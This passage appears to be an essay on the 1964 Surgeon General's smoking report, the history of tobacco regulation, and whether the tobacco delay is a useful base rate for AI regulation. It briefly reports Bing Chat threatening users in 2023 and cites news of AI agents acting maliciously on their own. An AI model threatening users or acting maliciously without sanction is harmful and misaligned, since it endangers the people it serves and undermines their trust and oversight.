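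Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues had examined tissue from the windpipes and bronchi of 402 men without knowing who had smoked. They found three changes more often in smokers: missing cilia (the tiny hairs that clear the airways), extra layers of cells in the lining, and cells with abnormal nuclei. The most severe change short of invasive cancer combined all three, with five or more rows of cells, all of them abnormal. They never found it in men who had not smoked regularly. It appeared in 4.3% of tissue sections from men who smoked one to two packs a day, 11.4% from men who smoked more, and 14.3% from smokers who had died of lung cancer.

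This evidence suggested an intermediate step between smoking and cancer, visible in smokers who did not have cancer. Auerbach also examined a separate group of 72 men who had stopped smoking at least five years before they died, and found fewer abnormal cells in them than in current smokers. But milder changes also occurred in people with pneumonia, and some changes could reverse. The committee therefore concluded only that some of the advanced changes were "probably premalignant".

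The animal experiments had mixed results. Wynder and his colleagues had produced skin cancers in mice by painting condensed cigarette smoke on their shaved backs three times a week, usually for 15 months. Some other laboratories reproduced the result in mice and rabbits, but several failed to. Chemists had identified cancer-causing compounds in the smoke, but the best known, benzo(a)pyrene, could account for only a few per cent of the smoke's effect on the animals.

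Experiments in which animals inhaled smoke had still not produced lung cancer. Researchers who painted tar on the windpipes of 137 dogs reported one invasive cancer, a result no one had confirmed. But hamsters developed lung cancer when experimenters put dust containing benzo(a)pyrene, a compound in smoke, into their airways. The committee noted that no experiment had reproduced the way people smoke. It treated the animal work as supporting evidence, which seems right. Mouse skin is a poor model of a human lung, but the experimenters chose which mice to expose, so a hidden trait could not have caused both the exposure to tobacco and the cancer.

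### Applying the five criteria

The committee accepted that statistics could not prove causation. In *Criteria for Judgment*, it called whether an association is causal "a matter of judgment" and listed five criteria, none sufficient alone: consistency, strength, specificity, temporal relationship and coherence.

Consistency meant that different methods should give similar results, and for lung cancer they did. A bias shared by all the studies could also have made them agree. The committee could think of none that would affect such varied designs, except perhaps a constitutional trait, which it rejected as the main explanation. On strength, the committee estimated that the risk of lung cancer was nine to ten times as high for average smokers as for non-smokers, and at least 20 times as high for heavy smokers.

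Specificity is how well smoking predicts the disease, or the disease predicts smoking. About 90% of lung cancer in men was associated with cigarettes, which the committee considered highly specific. This was the least convincing of its five arguments, because most smokers never develop lung cancer, some non-smokers do, and smoking was associated with many other diseases. The temporal relationship was clearer, because people usually began smoking decades before they fell ill. The committee acknowledged that the first changes in their cells might have occurred before they began smoking, but it knew of no evidence that they had.

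Coherence meant that a causal link should fit the other known facts about the disease. Across 11 countries, cigarette consumption in 1930 correlated with men's lung cancer death rates in 1950. American men died of the disease 1.5 times as often as women in 1930 and more than six times as often by about 1960, consistent with women having started smoking later and smoked less. Adjusting for smoking habits reduced men's excess in 1953 from fivefold to 1.4-fold. Among Seventh-day Adventists, few of whom smoke, researchers found a tenth of the expected cases among men.

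The committee did not apply its criteria evenly. Parascandola and colleagues compared its verdicts on four cancers with the odds ratios they got by pooling the case-control studies:

| Cancer | Pooled odds ratio | Did the committee call smoking a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.43 | Yes, in men |
| Larynx | 4.52 | Yes, in men |
| Oesophagus | 2.38 | No |
| Bladder | 2.28 | No |

The committee discussed specificity and timing only for lung cancer. In practice, it seems to have relied mostly on strength and coherence, and it made no causal claim where the pooled ratio was below 3. Later research clearly linked smoking to all four cancers, so the committee erred by being too cautious.

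The main conclusion of *Smoking and Health*, the 1964 Surgeon General's report, was that "cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men" and that the effect "far outweighs all other factors". The report limited this conclusion to men because no cohort results for women were available yet, but it said the evidence on women pointed the same way. It found causation unproven for coronary disease, but said it was more prudent to assume a causal link than "to suspend judgment until no uncertainty remains".

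The committee also judged smoking a large enough hazard to warrant "appropriate remedial action". It named no measures, because Terry and the organisations he consulted had left recommendations to a second phase of work, which never fully took place. Terry released the report on 11 January 1964, choosing a Saturday partly to limit its effect on the stock market. The report led the news across the country.

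### American regulation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted first. In June 1964 it issued a rule requiring cigarette companies to warn, on packs and in advertisements, that smoking could cause death from cancer. Before the rule took effect, Congress replaced it with a weaker law, the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The Act required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It did not require warnings in advertisements, and it barred the FTC from requiring them for four years.

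In 1967 a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements must also give time to the case against smoking. The three main networks showed 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, and broadcasters no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages. The cigarette companies moved their money to other advertising, and their spending on magazine advertisements rose from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976.

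The next large restrictions on marketing came from lawsuits. In November 1998 the four biggest cigarette companies settled claims by 46 states for the cost of treating smokers. Under this Master Settlement Agreement they promised to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and closed the Tobacco Institute. As a contract, the agreement binds only the companies that signed it. In August 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public about smoking. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first of these in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

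In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over how companies make and market tobacco products. The FDA can order companies to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it, and it cannot ban all cigarettes. The law banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes and left menthol to the agency, which proposed a ban in 2022. The Trump administration withdrew that proposal in January 2025. The law also called for picture warnings on packs, but lawsuits by tobacco companies delayed them for more than a decade.

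### British regulation

The British government banned cigarette advertisements on television from 1 August 1965, more than five years before the American ban took effect. Warnings on packs began in 1971 under a voluntary agreement with the tobacco companies. Parliament did not ban most other tobacco advertising until 2002. England banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places, including pubs, on 1 July 2007. Scotland had introduced a similar ban the year before.

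The newest British law goes further than any of these. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027 it will be an offence anywhere in the United Kingdom to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). People in this group, the oldest of whom turn 18 on the day the rule starts, will never be able to buy tobacco legally. Adults may not buy it for them, and retailers who break the rule risk a fixed penalty or prosecution. As of December 2026, shops can still sell cigarettes to anyone aged 18 or over. Other parts of the law, including limits on free samples and large discounts, took effect on 29 October.

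### Smoking rates since the report

Americans aged 15 and over smoked an average of 138 cigarettes a year in 1910 and 3,986 in 1961. The Surgeon General's 2014 review gives later figures for people aged 18 and over, so the two series do not match exactly:

| Year | Cigarettes per American adult | Regulation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | About 4,400 | No required health warnings |
| 1966 | 4,197 | First warnings on packs |
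| 1970 | 3,969 | Anti-smoking messages on television and radio |
| 2012 | About 1,200 | Settlement and FDA authority in force |

Consumption fell every year from 1967 to 1970, while broadcasters carried the anti-smoking messages, and rose after the messages ended. In the review's data, it has fallen every year since 1973. Most of the decline therefore came before the FDA had any authority over cigarettes. Taxes, public information, local smoking bans and changing attitudes all contributed, but national totals are not enough to determine how much each mattered.

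About 40% of American adults smoked in 1964, and 11.5% did in 2021. *UK smoking falls below one in 10*, an article on the news site Clearing the Air, reports official estimates that 9.8% of adults in the United Kingdom smoked in 2025. American doctors' smoking rate fell much sooner than the public's, from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964 and about 2% by 2006–07.

### Why regulation took so long

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to the evidence, with advice from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They published a promise to put public health first and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Kessler found that for about half a century the companies had publicly denied dangers they acknowledged in private.

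It is hard to say how much delay this campaign caused. In a 1966 survey, more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". The industry had made that argument, but so had sincere sceptics, and smokers had their own reasons to want to believe it. The 1965 law is stronger evidence that the industry delayed regulation, because a federal agency had already issued a tougher rule and the industry used its connections in government to get a weaker law instead.

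Politicians from tobacco-growing states helped delay regulation. They also had influence over the American Medical Association, which needed their votes against public health insurance. In 1964 the association opposed compulsory warning labels, and its brochure for the public described experts as divided. Tobacco-state politics cannot fully explain the delay, however, because Britain had no tobacco-growing regions to protect and still did not ban smoking in English pubs until 2007.

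Tobacco duty was one of the British government's largest sources of revenue in the 1950s, which gave ministers a reason to avoid measures that would sharply reduce smoking. But they could still have discouraged smoking by raising the duty, which can bring in more money because many smokers keep buying cigarettes when the price goes up.

American agencies also lacked legal power. The FTC could act against misleading advertisements but had no general authority over cigarettes. In 1964 and 1965, federal health officials rejected proposals to give the FDA that authority as impractical and unacceptable to the public. The FDA claimed it in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. These gaps slowed regulation, but they were partly a result of the political resistance, since Congress could have closed them at any time.

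Officials were reluctant to interfere with a habit that many voters shared. Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, said in 1962 that it was not the federal government's role "to tell citizens to stop smoking". The 1964 committee made this position easier to defend by calling smoking a habituation rather than an addiction. It followed a World Health Organization definition that Maurice Seevers, the committee's only pharmacologist, had helped to write. If smoking was a free choice, a warning on the pack could seem sufficient. No Surgeon General's report described nicotine as addictive until 1988.

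The argument from free choice became much weaker when researchers found that smoke also harmed people who had not chosen to smoke. Studies published in 1981 linked other people's smoke to lung cancer, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that it caused the disease in healthy non-smokers. The number of American communities with laws against smoking in public places almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. In 1988 Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of two hours or less.

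## The tobacco delay as a base rate for AI regulation

People who want governments to regulate AI soon often cite tobacco as a warning. In Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* (2026), Greg Wilson, who writes about the software industry, says that, judging by tobacco, he thinks the time needed to build enough legal, political and public pressure to rein in technology companies is "measured in decades". He repeats the argument in Third Bit's *Regulation Works* (2026), where he adds AI to a list of industries that have cast doubt on evidence of harm. Wilson says the 1998 tobacco settlement came 40 years after a clear scientific finding, but he dates that finding to 1950, so the gap is 48 years.

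In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) focuses more on who produces the evidence. She cites research finding that 88% of AI faculty at a few leading universities had at some point worked for or received funding from big technology companies, and compares this with the tobacco industry's interference in medical research. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reports that experts also pointed to late action on tobacco when they urged California to regulate AI companies in 2025. The bill under debate, Senate Bill 53, became law that September.

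Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the most developed version of the argument. They think governments that insist on strong evidence before regulating AI can make that evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Technology companies also fund or employ many AI researchers. And a dangerous technology can have a good record until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

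Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they think weak evidence is a reason to hurry "process" regulation, which governs how developers work. If companies had to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess them and report serious incidents, governments would get the evidence they lack. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green's "always" is too strong even for tobacco, because doubts about the hospital interviews led Doll and Hill to start the British Doctors Study, which produced much better evidence.

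None of these writers uses the tobacco delay to make a numerical forecast, such as a probability that a government will license AI developers by 2040, though Wilson comes closest with "decades".

### Calculating the lag

To calculate a base rate for regulatory delay, a forecaster needs a start date, an end date and a set of comparable cases. For American tobacco regulation alone, the choice of dates changes the answer enormously:

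| Event | Year | Years after the 1950 studies | Years after the 1964 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report | 1964 | 14 | 0 |
| First labelling law | 1965 | 15 | 1 |
| End of television and radio advertising | 1971 | 21 | 7 |
| Master Settlement Agreement | 1998 | 48 | 34 |
| FDA authority over tobacco | 2009 | 59 | 45 |

The delay can therefore be counted as anything from one year to 59. Counting from 1950 shows how long governments took to act after the first large studies, and counting from 1964 shows how long they took after an official body had accepted the result. Starting from Müller's 1939 study would add 11 years to the first count. The choice of starting date matters even more for climate change. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming from human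 carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report 94 years later.

The end date for the tobacco delay should match the event being forecast. Someone predicting the first binding AI law should measure the delay to the labelling law, and someone predicting an agency with broad powers should measure it to 2009.

The table also limits how far the tobacco case supports Casper and colleagues' argument. Of the 59 years before the FDA gained authority, 45 came after the 1964 report. Better evidence might have shortened the first 14 years, but it would probably have shortened the other 45 much less, because the main obstacles by then were political.

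These figures measure the total delay. Nobody knows how much of it the industry caused, because nobody knows when governments would have acted without the industry's campaign. Other obstacles would have slowed regulation anyway, so the 59 years should not be read as how long an industry can hold off regulation by itself.

### Faster cases

Tobacco is one case, and people often choose it because the delay was so long. The delays for other hazards were shorter. Wilson gives dates for thalidomide, the London smog and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. Failure First's *Every Industry Has Done This* (2026) gives dates for the painkiller Vioxx, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review for the state's governor, gives them for seat belts.

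| Case | Start | Government response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Doctors link the drug to birth defects, 1961 | Stricter US drug law, 1962 | 1 |
| London smog | At least 4,000 deaths in four days, 1952 | Clean Air Act, 1956 | 4 |
| Vioxx | Data show a risk to the heart, 2000 | US drug safety law, 2007 | 7 |
| Seat belts | Volvo introduces the three-point belt, 1959 | US requires belts in new cars, 1968 | 9 |
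| Minamata | Residents develop severe symptoms, 1950s | Japan officially recognises the cause, 1968 | More than 10 |

The median of these five lags is seven years. Adding tobacco raises it to eight, whether its lag is measured to the first labelling law (15 years) or to FDA authority (59 years). Five hand-picked cases are too few for a forecast, and their end dates are not equivalent, since Japan's marks recognition of the cause rather than a new law. But they suggest that tobacco regulation was unusually slow.

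Some responses took only months. The first of the Boeing 737 MAX's two fatal crashes was in October 2018, and regulators grounded the plane about four and a half months later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered shutdowns and new safety requirements within four months of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In both cases the disaster was highly visible, and an agency already had the power to stop the product.

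The thalidomide case shows how much a regulator's existing powers matter. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the FDA, refused to approve the drug in the United States because she wanted more safety data. She was already withholding approval before anyone had linked the drug to the birth defects it caused in 10,000 or more children in other countries. The FDA had no comparable power over cigarettes in 1950. A forecaster would therefore do better to group past cases by whether a regulator could already act than to put every harmful product into one reference class.

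Slow cases are also easier to find. A dispute that lasts 50 years produces more lawsuits, archives and books than one that lasts five. Suppose governments regulate nine hazards after five years and a tenth after 50. The average lag is 9.5 years. If writers pick examples in proportion to how long each dispute lasted, they will pick the slow one 53% of the time, and the average lag among their examples will be about 29 years. Some collections openly select for delay. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation*, which discusses asbestos, belongs to a series called *Late lessons from early warnings*.

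A different way of selecting cases can make governments look too fast. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* (2026) counts the days from the first public report of an AI failure until a regulator can enforce a rule about it. The median is about 5.6 years, but it covers only the nine of 90 failures that had reached that point. Leaving out the other 81 probably makes the typical lag look too short, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Failure First also compares its median with the one to three years that regulators take to certify a new type of aircraft. That is a poor comparison, because certification starts with a company's application, not the discovery of a fault.

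All these lists cover only late regulation, so they leave out suspected hazards that turned out to be harmless and products that governments regulated too heavily. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives nuclear power as an example of overregulation, arguing that American rules tightened until new plants became uneconomical.

### How AI differs from cigarettes

The cohort studies of smoking counted deaths. Researchers can also count some harms from AI, such as fraud with cloned voices, but not deaths from a catastrophe that has not happened. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. If governments wait for the kind of evidence they had on smoking, they could take longer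 to regulate the most serious AI risks than they took with tobacco, or act too late.

Governments sometimes act on a prediction. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. But the chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, and manufacturers could use other gases in spray cans. Researchers have no equally well-tested theory of how an advanced AI system might escape control.

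Tobacco executives publicly denied dangers they acknowledged in private, whereas some leaders of AI companies warn about their own technology. Hiscott accepts that this limits the comparison, but she adds the cynical explanation that governments may let AI companies shape the rules if those companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve the problem. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, calls this a reversal of the tobacco strategy. He thinks the warnings drew politicians away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about the concentration of economic and computing power.

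Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. A deliberate strategy would explain this, but so would sincere worry among competitors unwilling to stop alone. Many academic scientists signed the warning too.

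How companies respond to specific rules is better evidence of their intentions than their warnings are. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that the big AI companies were lobbying for federal protection from state and local regulation. In 1965 a federal law also overrode stronger rules on cigarettes. The AI companies' warnings make their public statements less like those of the tobacco companies, but they are weak evidence that regulation will come sooner than it did for tobacco.

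AI also changes much faster than cigarettes did. A law that came 15 years after the first large studies of smoking still applied to much the same product. Bommasani and colleagues note that the United States took nearly a decade to require seat belts, and say that society has only a fraction of that time for AI. Cotra gives an example of how quickly evidence can go out of date. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed their tasks because they did not want to risk working without AI.

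Cotra expects the evidence on AI risk to remain much weaker than the evidence on smoking, but she thinks scientists could agree sooner than they did about tobacco, because there is so much to test and more researchers take catastrophic risks seriously with each new model. The speed of AI could therefore shorten both the scientific dispute and the time governments have to respond.

Governments have also started to regulate AI before scientists agree on its gravest risks. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). But an amendment postponed the Act's duties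 for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

If we date the evidence on AI's risks to 2009 or later, Europe's first broad AI law followed that evidence sooner than America's first cigarette label followed the evidence on smoking. This comparison is of little use for predicting how long strong regulation will take, since the FDA did not gain authority over cigarettes until 44 years after the labelling law.

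### How much evidence to wait for

Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The article argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy". To show where such language can lead, Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled calls for more evidence, one each from the debates on tobacco, climate change and AI, and ask readers to guess which is which. The three are strikingly similar, but this cannot show that the AI sceptics are wrong, because a person asking for more evidence about a harmless product would sound the same.

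Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which accepts simulations, historical cases and theoretical predictions as evidence, as well as observed harm. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great damage. The report uses tobacco to argue for disclosure, because the companies had kept their own research on the risks from the public, but adds that AI companies may have different motives. It also supports outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all on Casper and colleagues' list. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much evidence should come before costly restrictions.

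Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using rough probabilities to justify restricting AI development. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that human extinction from AI has no useful reference class, because nothing like it has happened before. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of that risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. They conclude that governments should instead choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

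This objection is weaker against a base rate for regulatory delay, because governments have regulated many dangerous products, even if people disagree about which ones resemble AI. But a forecast of how long regulation will take cannot show how dangerous AI is or whether a particular rule would help. Tobacco can easily mislead people on this point because everyone now knows that the early warnings about smoking were right.

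Tobacco is also a poor guide to the harm of acting too soon. A mistaken warning on cigarette packs in 1950 would have done little damage, but a mistaken limit on AI could hold back medicine or science. Kapoor and Narayanan offer encryption as a different precedent in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The US government restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals, then lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They add that limits on advanced models would gain only a few months, because rivals soon catch up. They prefer strengthening the defences of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biological material. An essay in Lawfare argues that laws passed in haste contain mistakes in their details, and that these mistakes last.

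Others read the history of regulation as reassuring. *Cochrane's Law*, an essay by chandsooran, quotes the view that with looms, cars, aircraft and nuclear power there has "always been time to learn" and to regulate once people understood the problem. Societies did survive these technologies, but regulation came too late for many of the people whom thalidomide and cigarettes harmed. The argument also depends on the assumption that people will still be able to correct the mistake after the first serious accident, which those who fear a loss of control over AI dispute.

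Commenting on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development would make it worse. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. That is a fair correction, and rules requiring disclosure and incident reports come closest to meeting both conditions.

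Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is but shares their reluctance to relax scientific standards in policymaking. She expects looser standards to lead to vaccine bans more readily than to good AI rules. But she also thinks keeping the present standards has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is developing faster than scientists can study it. She hopes researchers will agree on enough, soon enough, to justify serious technical standards.
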